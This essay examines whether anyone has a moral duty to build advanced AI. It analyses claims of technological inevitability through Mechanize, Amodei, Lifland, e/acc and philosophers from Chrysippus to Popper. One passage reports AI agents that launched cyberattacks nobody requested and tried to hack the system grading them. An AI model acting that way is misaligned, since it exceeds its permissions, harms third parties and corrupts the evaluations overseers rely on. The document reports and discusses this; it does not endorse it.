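# Is There a Duty to Develop Powerful Technology? Inevitability, Obligation and the Race to Build Advanced AI

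## The claim that powerful technology must be built

One question in the ethics of technology is whether anyone can have a moral duty to develop a powerful technology. Such a duty is stronger than permission, because someone who has it does wrong by not developing the technology, unless there is a weightier reason not to. In the 2020s the debate has come to center on advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work, up to superintelligence. Many people developing such systems say that they must build them.

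"We must build it" can mean three things. It can be a prediction that someone will build it whatever we do. It can be a judgment that someone ought to build it because the world would be better off with it. Or it can mean that we in particular ought to build it before somebody else does. These claims need different support. History and economics bear on the prediction. The judgment depends on the benefits and harms, and on whose benefits and harms count. The claim that we in particular ought to build it depends on how we compare with the other possible builders.

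A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the others, just as a forecaster can be sure that a hurricane will hit the coast without thinking that it should. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely independently of what societies choose and shapes those societies. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a comparison of rival accounts of AI, finds this view among people who want opposite things. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a global "off-switch" for work on superintelligence, describes a course toward catastrophe that only drastic collective action can change. "Determinism" is a loose label for this position, since a disaster that governments could avert is not inevitable. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen rejects determinism in theory, but the paper argues that his optimism still rests on an inevitability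 driven by markets. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the prediction of inevitability outright, arguing that technology follows money and regulation changes where the money is.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes versions of all three claims in a single sentence. Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because it is possible to build it safely. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. A pause could be infeasible and still be the best outcome, so the claim that it is infeasible does not support the claim that it is undesirable.

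Eli Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes the same sentence in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and separates its claims in roughly this way. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then seriously attempt an international deal. Lifland would resume only if talks failed and China's government seemed set on racing, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. This position rejects the claim that a pause is undesirable, treats its feasibility as something to find out by trying, and accepts the need to be first only under those conditions.

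The dispute is pressing in December 2026 because AI is advancing quickly and methods of control lag behind. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies, with similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) reports that progress has become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The same essay describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system grading them. AI cannot yet build its own successor without human involvement, but Amodei thinks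 it may be able to soon. Lifland does not expect researchers to learn within a year or two how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, meaning to make it reliably act as people intend.

### An argument for hastening the inevitable

An essay from Mechanize, a company founded in 2025, makes the case for building unusually bluntly. Mechanize makes simulated workplaces, benchmarks and grading systems for training and testing AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) quotes its long-term goal as "the full automation of valuable work across the economy". By September 2026 Google had completed a deal to hire talent from the company, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the essay's three writers, had joined Google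 DeepMind in August.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. Barriers may slow the water, but it still reaches the valley floor. Their argument can be summarized as three premises and a conclusion.

1. Technologies arrive in a roughly fixed order, which physical constraints and economic incentives determine, whatever people choose.
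2. Resistance can delay a technology that offers quick, overwhelming advantages, but cannot prevent it.
3. Full automation of the economy is desirable, because its benefits will likely far exceed its costs.
4. So we should hasten full automation instead of delaying it.

Barnett and colleagues support the first premise with cases of simultaneous invention, such as the telephone, and the second with failed controls, such as American limits on encryption in the 1990s. They then have to show that full automation is the kind of technology the second premise describes, and they do this by contrasting two ways of cleaning rooms. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. AI that replaces workers can therefore expand in a way that AI that assists them cannot, and Barnett and colleagues infer that it will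 win in the long run in virtually every job.

Premises 1 and 2 are factual claims, while premise 3 is a value judgment that the conclusion depends on. Someone who accepted the first two premises but thought full automation would be a calamity could reasonably conclude that people should delay it for as long as possible, since premise 2 grants that delay can work. Yet most of the essay defends the factual premises. Its defense of premise 3 is two paragraphs long, and the promised benefits are material abundance, medical cures that could extend billions of lives, an unprecedented age of invention and perhaps an end to chronic pain. The essay mentions costs without listing any.

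Matthew Barnett, one of the essay's three writers, had guessed in an article earlier in 2025 that human wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Luke Drago quotes this guess in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay. Mechanize answers that people could live on investments, government support or charity, and points out that rich countries already redistribute income on a large scale. Drago doubts that governments would keep this up once they no longer needed their citizens' work. On either view, the value of full automation depends partly on what governments do with the proceeds, which a fixed order of invention does not settle.

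Premise 3 also falls short of the conclusion, because showing that a thing is good does not show that it is better sooner. The essay does give a reason to hurry, since late cures cannot help people who have already died. But waiting could also make the technology safer. Amodei argues that an extra year or two spent on alignment, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Barnett and colleagues do not discuss the risk of losing control of AI. Amodei, like them, rejects stopping, but he disagrees with them about how much builders can change. They think humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same way whatever it chooses, while he thinks the size of the risk depends heavily on what builders and governments choose.

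Drago objects that nobody needs to recruit engineers for something inevitable, and the essay does end with a job advertisement. The objection applies better to the essay's rhetoric than to its logic. Barnett and colleagues say that the technology's arrival is certain but leave the date open, so a company can hire people to bring the date forward without contradiction. It would be inconsistent to do so while treating the date as already settled, and the essay's more sweeping sentences about a future that is already written come close to treating it that way.

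The word "we" also changes meaning in the course of the essay. It refers to humanity in the claim that events will unfold regardless of what "we" choose, but to a company in the claim that the only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution "ourselves" or wait for others. Strictly, the essay concludes only that acceleration is desirable, and many desirable things are nobody's duty. Anyone who wanted to derive a duty to build from this argument would also have to explain what kind of duty it is and who has it.

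### Kinds of duty and who bears them

In *What Makes Right Actions Right*, the British philosopher W. D. Ross draws a useful distinction between duties proper and what he called prima facie duties, which philosophers now usually call pro tanto duties. A pro tanto duty is a real moral reason to act that other reasons can outweigh. If I have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, I have a pro tanto duty to turn up, but I may break the promise to help the victims of an accident. My duty proper, or all-things-considered duty, is what I should do after weighing every reason. Ross had no formula for this weighing. As the university notes *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory* explain, one studies the situation until one forms a considered opinion that one duty is more pressing, and it is never more than an opinion. Ross did think that the duty not to harm people is generally stronger than the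 duty to benefit them, which matters for anyone who offers large benefits at some risk to others.

Ross takes another distinction, between perfect and imperfect duties, from Immanuel Kant. A perfect duty requires a definite act, such as keeping a particular promise or paying a particular debt. An imperfect duty, such as the duty to relieve distress, requires a person to pursue some end but leaves open how, when and how much. Kant, as Ross reads him, allowed no exception to a perfect duty for the sake of an imperfect one; Ross disagreed, as the case of the accident shows. Whether a duty is perfect or imperfect is independent of whether it is pro tanto, meaning that other reasons can defeat it.

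Amodei's career shows how much latitude a general duty to do good can leave. He started as a biologist hoping to find treatments for major diseases, and moved into AI in 2014 after deciding that it would eventually be the most effective way to speed up that work. If there is a duty to help cure disease, both Amodei and the colleagues who stayed in biology may have been acting on it. Anyone who claims that a general duty to do good requires building advanced AI has to show why the other ways of doing good are not enough.

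A duty also has to belong to someone. A researcher can choose what to work on, object or resign. A firm can set its own pace and hold a model back. A state can pass laws that bind every firm on its territory and can negotiate with other states. Humanity as a whole could do more than any of them, but no body decides on its behalf, so any duty it has must be divided into duties of particular people and institutions to do their share or to organize the others. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) argues that technologists have special responsibilities, partly because advanced technology lets them do what nobody could otherwise do, and partly because they benefit from a shared practice that serves common ends. This is a good reason to expect more of engineers than of bystanders, but it doesn't settle whether they have a duty to build a particular system, to build it carefully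 or to refuse. Competition doesn't relieve them of that decision either, and Drago likens "the incentives made me do it" to the plea of following orders.

Having a duty is also different from having the right to decide. Karpf asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive proposes to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

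Nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Philosophers call this principle "ought implies can" and usually credit it to Kant. Developers often rely on it without saying so. A company that cannot stop AI worldwide has no duty to do so, but it can still stop its own work, and several governments acting together may be able to do what no company can. The principle also applies to duties to build. Nobody can have a duty to build safe superintelligence if nobody can build it, and Amodei concedes this by promising to stop if safe building proved impossible.

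Being able to build something does not show that people ought to build it. The technological imperative, the idea that people should or must build whatever they can, treats the step from "can" to "ought" as obvious. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) finds a similar assumption in AI ethics, where work on alignment asks how to give artificial general intelligence human values and so presupposes that building it is a good idea. The paper suggests that general intelligence may carry risks of its own, even in a system that works as designed. It does not call for a ban, but it argues that proponents must show that the risks are manageable.

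### Developing, deploying and the grounds for a duty

Developing a technology means making a working version of it, and deploying it means putting it to use. Barnett and colleagues rely on this difference when they allow that societies may regulate how people use a transformative technology but doubt that societies can forgo it entirely. The difference is clear for most technologies. A vaccine stored in a freezer, for example, has been developed but has no effect until someone receives it.

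AI blurs the line between developing a technology and deploying it. A company can withhold a model from the public and still use it internally to write code and run experiments for its successor. Amodei's proposals for legislation therefore treat training, internal deployment and commercial release as separate points at which a government could step in. They include a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that such a rule, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide distributions, but they show that using a model inside a laboratory is part of development.

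Developers and governments give three grounds for a duty to build powerful AI. The ground determines how far the duty extends and whether it covers public release. The first is that AI could cure diseases and reduce poverty, so withholding it would leave people worse off. A duty on this ground has to include deployment, because people benefit only if the AI is used. The second is that if someone less careful will build the technology anyway, a careful developer may do better to build it too. Much then depends on whether the careful developer changes what the others do. The third is rivalry between states, which fear that an adversary will gain decisive power by building the technology first. They could fear this even of a careful adversary, and a state might respond by possessing a system that it never sells.

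## What it means to call a technology inevitable, and whether a duty follows

A developer who argues that someone less careful will build a technology anyway is making a forecast, and people who make such forecasts often call the technology inevitable. David Klotz observes in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that public discussion increasingly treats artificial general intelligence as a question of "when" rather than "if". But "inevitable" has several meanings, and scholars used it loosely long before anyone applied it to AI. The encyclopedia article *Determinism in History* reports that historians and philosophers have called events necessary in at least three fundamentally different senses, one of which is fate, a power that acts on history from outside. For technology, the useful distinctions concern what people could do to stop it and how many would have to act.

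### An eclipse, a telephone and a contract

The solar eclipse that will cross southern Spain and North Africa on August 2, 2027, is strictly inevitable, meaning that it will happen whatever anyone does. The legal philosopher Rudolf Stammler asked why people who thought socialism was as certain as an eclipse needed a party to bring it about. The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov replied in *The Role of the Individual in History* (1898) that socialism would come about through what people did, whereas human action is not among the causes of a lunar eclipse, so only the inmates of a lunatic asylum would found a party to promote one.

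On February 14, 1876, Alexander Graham Bell applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray notified the patent office of a similar device the same day. If both had given up, somebody else would probably have made one before long, since many inventors understood telegraphy and a successful telephone could make a fortune. Still, somebody had to choose to build it. If the telephone was inevitable, that was because people would predictably make that choice. Such a forecast is based on people's motives and abilities, and it does not require determinism, the thesis that earlier events fix everything that happens later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, parts of the world could be highly predictable even if the world were not deterministic.

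Now suppose a city wants to install facial recognition cameras and only two firms can do the work. If one declines, the other will take the contract, but if both decline, the city goes without. The cameras are conditionally inevitable, meaning they will go up unless enough of the people able to install them agree not to. Each firm can truthfully say that its own refusal would change nothing, but it does not follow that a joint refusal would change nothing. People who say "it will happen anyway" often wrongly infer the second claim from the first.

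The telephone was conditionally inevitable too, since its inventors could in principle have agreed not to build it. The difference is that someone who says people will predictably build a technology has already predicted that they won't agree to stop, while someone who says they will build it unless they agree to stop has left that open. This is roughly where Amodei and Lifland disagree, since Amodei calls a pause infeasible and Lifland wants to try for one and see if it works.

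A conditionally inevitable technology is harder to prevent when more people could build it. Suppose ten firms could each build a system, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, so there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one builds it, even though every firm is reluctant. With three firms, that chance falls to about 27 percent. An agreement that the firms can check and enforce would change these odds, because each firm's refusal would then depend on the others'.

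Historians often use the word in a sense between those of the eclipse and the contract. In *Inevitability in History*, the philosopher Monroe Beardsley (1971) considered the claim that the Tet offensive, a surprise attack on the cities of South Vietnam in early 1968, made the withdrawal of American troops inevitable. Beardsley argued that a historian who says this cannot mean that the troops would have left whatever anyone did, because somebody had to order them home and arrange transport. The historian must mean that, because of the offensive, opponents could no longer have prevented the withdrawal, though they might have delayed it.

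Claims of inevitability are hard to establish because they rule out an indefinite number of ways that opponents could have prevented the outcome, and a single well-supported exception refutes them. Beardsley also noticed that people tend to overlook extreme measures, which makes history look more inevitable than it is. For example, someone who says that a presidential candidate's blunders made the rival's election inevitable is thinking about votes and ignoring the possibility of assassination. Similarly, people who say that no government could stop AI may be thinking of the laws governments usually pass, not of what governments might do after a disaster.

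Being able to explain an event does not make it inevitable. *Notes on Ernest Nagel's Philosophy of History* discusses the philosopher J. R. Lucas's remark that historians can come to feel that explaining why something happened means explaining why it had to happen. In *Determinism and Inevitability*, a reply to Beardsley, Arthur Danto (1971) held that calling an event inevitable means more than saying that earlier events determined it. We can explain very well how the telephone came about without knowing what a determined effort to suppress it would have achieved.

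Beardsley's definition is more useful to a historian than to a builder, because it covers only what opponents could do and takes everybody else's desires as given. Beardsley granted that the withdrawal would not have happened if President Nixon had not wanted it. The head of an AI company is in Nixon's position. Outsiders can treat the company's ambitions as fixed when they make forecasts, but the person who sets those ambitions can't use the forecast as a reason for having them.

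### The Idle Argument

Ancient philosophers argued about what a settled future means for people deciding what to do, and their standard example was calling a doctor. Cicero, in *de Fato*, a treatise written in 44 BC that survives only in part, reports an argument that runs like this:

1. If fate has settled that you will recover from your illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
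2. If fate has settled that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. Fate has settled one or the other.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The Greeks called this the idle or lazy argument, because anyone who followed it would never do anything. The Stoics believed that everything happens by fate, so Chrysippus, who led their school in the third century BC, accepted premise 3 and attacked premise 1. He said that some fated events are simple. If fate has settled that Socrates will die on a certain day, he will die that day whatever he does. Other events need something else to happen as well. Laius cannot father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with a woman, and Milo cannot wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. Chrysippus called such things "confatal", meaning that fate settles them together. If fate has settled that you will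 recover, it may also have settled that you will call the doctor who cures you.

The argument depends on confusing two claims. If you will recover, then you will recover "whether or not" you call a doctor, but only in the trivial sense that you will recover and will either call or not. Calling is pointless only if you would still have recovered without calling, and that doesn't follow from the fact that you will recover.

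Cicero reports that Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, preferred to attack fate itself. Carneades argued that if a chain of earlier causes produces everything, nothing is in our power; but some things are in our power, so not everything happens by fate. This objection concerns freedom, whereas the Idle Argument concerns whether acting has any point, so Chrysippus could answer one without answering the other. On freedom, he compared a person to a cylinder. Someone has to push a cylinder to start it, but it rolls because of its shape. In the same way, events prompt us to act, but our character accounts for how we respond. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends one ancient version of the Idle Argument as a sound objection to the Stoics, but finds many of Alexander's other arguments unconvincing.

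Predictions about technology don't require anything as strong as Stoic fate, but the events they predict are clearly confatal. A prediction that somebody will build advanced AI also assumes that thousands of engineers will go to work, that investors will pay them and that governments will let them. Anyone who infers that opposing AI is pointless because it is coming anyway repeats the Idle Argument, and the same inference would show that building it is pointless too. People rarely draw that second conclusion. The Mechanize essay avoids it by leaving open when the technology will arrive, but if builders can make it arrive sooner, opponents can presumably delay it.

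### Joining a revolution that is coming anyway

Marxists faced the same problem in politics. The *Communist Manifesto* declares the fall of the bourgeoisie and the victory of the proletariat "equally inevitable". Critics often cite the phrase as evidence of Marx's determinism, according to Socialist Studies' *Historical Inevitability* (2024). Yet Marxists also asked people to risk prison and death for that victory. In "Historical Inevitability and Human Agency in Marxism" (1986), the philosopher G. A. Cohen asks why anyone should struggle to bring about socialism if it is inevitable.

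Cohen's answer is based on a line from his earlier book *Karl Marx's Theory of History*, which Ben Burgis quotes in Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022). For Marx, the revolution is inevitable because of what people, being rational, are bound to do, not in spite of what they do. This applies Chrysippus's reply to politics, since victory is predictable partly because people will struggle for it, and so its certainty is no reason to give up the struggle.

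That explains why workers as a group should not stay at home. It doesn't explain why any particular worker should go out, since the revolution will presumably succeed without that person, and the benefits will reach people who took no risks. One possible reason is that fairness requires those who gain from a dangerous common effort to share the danger. Another is that a particular worker might affect when the revolution comes and how many people it kills. In *Equality*, one of his 1996 Gifford Lectures, Cohen says that classical Marxists thought equality inevitable, but not its date or the harm done in reaching it.

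An engineer deciding whether to join an AI company because AI is coming anyway is in a similar position, but the reason from fairness doesn't apply. Building AI is well-paid work, so people who stay out of it aren't leaving a burden to others. If anyone bears a burden, it is the person who turns the job down while competitors take it. The engineer might still affect when AI arrives and how much harm it does, and that could be a reason either to join or to refuse.

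Cohen also thought that believing in inevitability had done Marxists intellectual harm. In Prague in 1964, he asked his uncle, who was editing a communist journal there, what justice had to do with communist politics. The uncle said he was not interested in morals. When Cohen suggested that a lifelong communist must have a strong moral commitment, the uncle insisted he was fighting for his class. Cohen thought this attitude was faithful to classical Marxism. Marxists believed equality was both inevitable and welcome, so working out why it was welcome seemed a waste of time. Then their predictions failed. The industrial working class never became the immense majority of the population, and natural resources proved too limited for the promised abundance. Marxists and former Marxists had to take up the moral philosophy their predecessors had neglected. People who are sure that AI is coming have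 the same temptation to skip the question of why it would be good, and would be just as unprepared to answer it if AI came late or in an unexpected form.

### Whether, when, by whom and in what form

People who call a technology inevitable usually combine several forecasts that can have very different probabilities. By 1876 someone was very likely to make a telephone within a few decades, but it was much less likely to be Bell, in that year, with a patent that let one company control the American business for a long time. The Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin drew part of this distinction. According to Z. A. Jordan's *Philosophy and Ideology* (1963), Bukharin thought that Marxists could predict the direction of social change but not when events would occur, because they did not know how fast the change would happen.

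The most careful general statement of technological inevitability is probably the "technological completion conjecture", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) and used again in *Superintelligence* (2014). It states that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could give them.

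"Basic capabilities" are general powers, such as being able to talk to someone a thousand miles away. The conjecture does not predict any particular device, so one could accept it and still think the telephone might have turned out very differently. For AI, it would cover the ability to automate most intellectual work, but not any particular company's method.

It also gives no date, so it would hold equally well whether people obtained a capability in 2030 or in 2530. But a delay of a century matters a great deal to the people who live through it.

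The most important part of the conjecture is its condition that development continues. Development could cease because humanity went extinct, because civilization collapsed and never recovered, or perhaps because the world decided to stop and had the means to keep to that decision. The inevitability is therefore conditional. The conjecture does count against one popular policy, a permanent ban on a single technology while research carries on everywhere else, since it implies that someone would eventually obtain the capability anyway. It does not count against a thirty-year ban. Bostrom gives reasons for thinking the conjecture plausible, but nobody could verify it without waiting for development to finish, and a single important capability that people permanently left undeveloped while research continued would refute it.

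In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that technology policy can still make a difference, because it matters who develops a technology, when and in what circumstances, and governments can affect all of this, for instance by funding some kinds of research and not others.

Cohen makes a related point about form in *Hegel in Marx*, another of the Gifford Lectures. He calls the classical Marxist idea of politics "obstetric" because the new society grows inside the old one, and the revolutionary is a midwife who helps deliver it but does not design it. Marx therefore saw no need to describe a socialist society in detail, and mocked the idea of writing recipes for the kitchens of the future. Cohen thinks this view is false and did a great deal of damage, because socialists who took power had not worked out what to do with it. Unless people write the recipes, he says, they have no reason to expect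 food they will like. People who are certain that something will come can become careless about what form it takes.

### Duty and blame when nobody could refrain

If advanced AI is inevitable in the strongest sense, meaning that it will arrive whatever anyone does, then nobody can have a duty to prevent it or to see that someone builds it. AI needs builders, so it could be inevitable in this sense only if at least some people were unable to refrain from building it. Those people would be like the Moon, which we don't say ought to pass in front of the Sun and don't blame for an eclipse. Since "ought implies can", nobody could have a duty to prevent AI. A duty to see that someone builds it would be just as odd, because nobody could violate it. Kant similarly said that commands do not apply to a perfectly good will, because it would do the right thing anyway.

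In *Historical Inevitability*, a 1953 lecture published as an essay the next year, Isaiah Berlin argued that if people seriously believed impersonal forces settle everything, they would have to give up much of the language they use to praise, blame and hold one another responsible. Berlin did not claim to have refuted determinism, but argued that hardly anyone who professes it talks or lives accordingly, and that it offers a tempting excuse to people who would prefer not to answer for what they have done. Other philosophers, including Ernest Nagel, replied that we constantly explain people's conduct by its causes and still hold them responsible for it, so determinism need not have the drastic effects Berlin feared. This seems right for determinism in general, but Berlin's point still has force against AI builders who invoke inevitability only to escape blame. If they can't be blamed for AI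 because it was coming regardless, they also can't take credit for it or claim to have acted out of duty.

However, people may be to blame even for things they could not have avoided doing. In "Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility" (1969), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a man called Jones who decides, for his own reasons, to do something wrong. Unknown to Jones, a man called Black was ready to force him to do it if he wavered. Jones never wavers, so Black never acts. Jones could not have avoided doing it, but most people think he is to blame. If Frankfurt is right, a researcher who builds a dangerous system out of ambition can't escape blame by showing afterward that the system was inevitable, since the inevitability had nothing to do with why the researcher built it. Philosophers still argue over whether Frankfurt's example works, but it casts doubt on strict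 inevitability as an excuse.

Even if someone were certain to build a harmful technology, any particular engineer might be free not to. Nicholas Vrousalis discusses a similar case in *Lamentation in the face of historical necessity*. The radical theologian Thomas Müntzer set up a democratic council in the German town of Mühlhausen during the Peasants' War, and the authorities captured and executed him in 1525. Marxists believed that nobody could have abolished exploitation so early, because industry had not developed enough. If they were right, and "ought implies can", then nobody at the time had a duty to abolish it. Vrousalis accepts this inference but denies that it settles what Müntzer should have done, because people can resist an evil that they cannot yet end. He does not say that everyone must resist when there is no hope of success, and he treats Müntzer's stand as admirable beyond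 what duty required. An engineer who refuses to work on a system that others will certainly build could claim similar credit, though much less of it, because resigning rarely puts an engineer's life at risk.

Technologies are almost never strictly inevitable, so the weaker senses of the word matter more. If people will build a technology because of what they predictably choose, each of them still makes a choice and can have duties about when and how to go ahead. If they will build it unless enough of them agree not to, they may also have a duty to find out whether the others would agree. The firm in the camera example can ask its rival before it signs. Whether the rival shares its doubts or is eager to start, the answer gives the firm a better reason for what it does next than the assumption that the cameras are going up anyway.

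### From "can" and "will" to "ought"

Hasan Ozbekhan, a planner and systems theorist, gave the technological imperative its best-known formulation in an essay subtitled *"Can" Implies "Ought"* (1968). The phrase reverses Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can", and Ozbekhan meant it as a criticism. Feasibility should be one consideration in deciding how to reach goals that people have chosen on other grounds. Ozbekhan thought modern societies had made it a goal in itself, so that once engineers showed something was possible, people treated it as something that should be done.

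Taken literally, the principle that "can" implies "ought" creates contradictory duties. People can build a given weapon and can also leave it unbuilt, so they would have a duty to do both. A defender could restrict the principle to new abilities, but would then have to explain why a new ability to build should count for more than the old ability to refrain. The natural explanation is that new abilities have usually made life better. That is sensible, but it is a value judgment backed by a claim about the past, and people who accept it may still ask whether that record applies to technologies that could go wrong all at once.

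Karl Popper attacked a different step, from "will" to "ought", in chapter 22 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). His main target was historicism, the idea that the social sciences should aim above all at predicting the course of history. He called the ethical theory that comes with it "moral futurism", which holds that the right side is the side that will prevail. Popper thought this was the old doctrine that might is right, with future might in place of present might. Even if historians could prove that a brutal dictatorship will rule the world in fifty years, nobody would have a duty to help it along. Whether to adopt the morality of the future is itself a moral question, which no prediction can answer. Popper added that Marx, whose hatred of exploitation was plainly moral, would not seriously have defended moral futurism if he had seen what it implied.

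A moral futurist's one decent reply is that people in the future will know more than we do, so their approval is evidence that a change is good. We do think this about the abolition of slavery. But the evidence is weak when the change also shapes the people who will judge it. People who grow up in a fully automated economy may be content with it because they have known nothing else, and might have been just as content with its opposite.

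Marx's image of what people can do about an inevitable future has lasted better than his prediction of that future. In the preface to *Capital*, he wrote that a society that has discovered the law of its own movement cannot skip the natural stages of its development, but it can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". These two aims can conflict, because the fastest transition may be the most painful. A developer who speeds up the transition to advanced AI does not thereby make it easier, and those who want to slow it down are often trying to make it less painful. Marx also took for granted that the new society would be welcome, and nobody would want to hasten a future they expected to be terrible.

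Effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022, argues from physics that technological progress is inevitable. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who first wrote under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), Verdon and a co-founder say that the movement follows the "will of the universe", by which they mean a thermodynamic bias toward larger and smarter civilizations that are better at capturing and using free energy. They draw on the physicist Jeremy England, who has argued that matter with an outside source of energy will, under some conditions, tend to settle into arrangements that absorb and dissipate more of it. From this they infer that people should stop trying to hold technology back.

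The physics doesn't support a prediction that strong. The second law of thermodynamics implies that the total entropy of an isolated system will not decrease, apart from tiny fluctuations. A solar system without life satisfies the law as well as one full of data centers, because its star radiates energy away in either case. England's results concern particular kinds of driven systems and do not imply that every planet with a civilization will build superintelligence. Even if they did, it would not follow that we ought to build it without a further premise about what is valuable. Bodies age and iron rusts in keeping with thermodynamics, and nobody thinks we ought to speed up either process. T. H. Huxley, Darwin's defender, argued similarly about natural selection in *Evolution and Ethics* (1893), holding that ethical progress depends on combating the cosmic process, not imitating it. Accelerationists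 often do hold that a universe with more intelligence and consciousness is better. People can reasonably argue about that, but the case for acceleration then rests entirely on that value, and it would be just as strong if thermodynamics predicted the opposite.

### Hastening a good outcome

The best reply to all this is that although inevitability alone doesn't show that we should build anything, we may as well have a technology sooner if it is coming anyway and will be good. For example, a town that is certain to get a new hospital can still have good reason to open it this year instead of next, because patients are waiting.

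This form of argument is sound, but the word "inevitable" adds little to it. Death is inevitable, yet much of medicine consists of delaying it. Some people favor hastening the death of a patient in great pain, but their reason is that it would be better for the patient. The argument about technology likewise needs three claims: the outcome is good on balance, the work in question brings it forward, and the benefit of having it sooner outweighs the disadvantages of hurrying. If all three are true, there is a reason to hurry, though not necessarily a duty.

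Inevitability weakens the case for building a technology. Suppose a technology would produce one unit of benefit each year and would arrive in ten years without your help. If your work brings it forward by two years, you add two units. If it would never arrive without you, your work would add about ninety units over the coming century. The more certain a technology is to arrive without you, the smaller the share of its benefits you can claim. A company that says AI is inevitable therefore can't also count every disease AI will ever cure among the results of its own work. It can count the benefits of the extra years, along with any harm from having less time to prepare.

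## Evidence that invention follows a fixed path

The sooner somebody else would have built a technology, the fewer extra years its builder can claim credit for. For more than a century, scholars have looked for evidence of how soon that would have been in cases where several people made the same discovery independently. Barnett and colleagues use such cases to support their premise that technologies arrive in a roughly fixed order.

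### What determinists claim

Technological determinism combines a claim about where technology comes from with a claim about what it does to societies, and people can accept either without the other. A historian might reject the first because they think governments and oil companies steered the development of the car, but accept the second because they think the car then reshaped cities.

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) defended qualified versions of two claims, that technology develops in a fixed order and that it shapes how society is organized. He held that a society cannot reach the steam-mill without passing through the hand-mill, or nuclear power without passing through electricity. He also held that each stage needs a certain kind of workforce. Craftsmen in the age of the hand-mill could work at home at varying hours, while the steam-mill needed less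 skilled workers who came to the factory and kept its schedule. But he did not think that machines settled who owned the factory, since the Soviet Union used much the same technology as capitalist countries. Marx had written that the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist, and Heilbroner thought "industrial manager" would have been more accurate.

In an essay in *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), edited by Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx, the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three ideas that writers call technological determinism. On the norm-based reading, a society judges technology only by efficiency and productivity and has stopped asking what it is for. Technology then seems to run by itself, but only because people hold these standards, which they could change. On the law-like reading, the past and the laws of nature allow only one course of technological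 development, and societies must adapt to it. On the unintended-consequences reading, technology has effects that nobody foresaw or can fully control, such as the damage refrigerants did to the ozone layer. Bimber argued that only the law-like reading deserves the name, because the norm-based reading makes human attitudes the cause and every kind of human action has unintended consequences.

Wyatt (2008), in *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism*, sorted determinism into four types by how people use it. Managers and politicians use justificatory determinism to defend their decisions, as when an employer says that new machines leave no choice but to cut jobs. Descriptive determinism is the view that technology develops apart from social forces and then causes social change. Methodological determinism is the research habit of starting with the technologies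 available to a society or organization, and Wyatt counted Heilbroner's work as an example. Normative determinism, which is close to Bimber's norm-based reading, is the view that technology has grown so large and complex that people can no longer control it. Scholars of technology spent years discrediting determinism, but people with products to sell kept talking about inevitability. Garlock, in *Contemporary Approaches for the Study of Technology and Society*, reports the political theorist Langdon Winner's remark that such talk had gone out of academic fashion.

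The Mechanize essay's argument is law-like in Bimber's terms. It is also justificatory in Wyatt's terms, because a company that works on automation uses it to defend automation. That is a reason to check the evidence carefully, but it doesn't make the claim false.

### The case for a fixed path

Heilbroner offered three pieces of evidence, which he described as suggestive, not as proof. People often invent the same thing at about the same time. Technology seldom leaps ahead. For example, nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to get power from the atom in 1700. And many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology will be able to do in twenty-five or fifty years.

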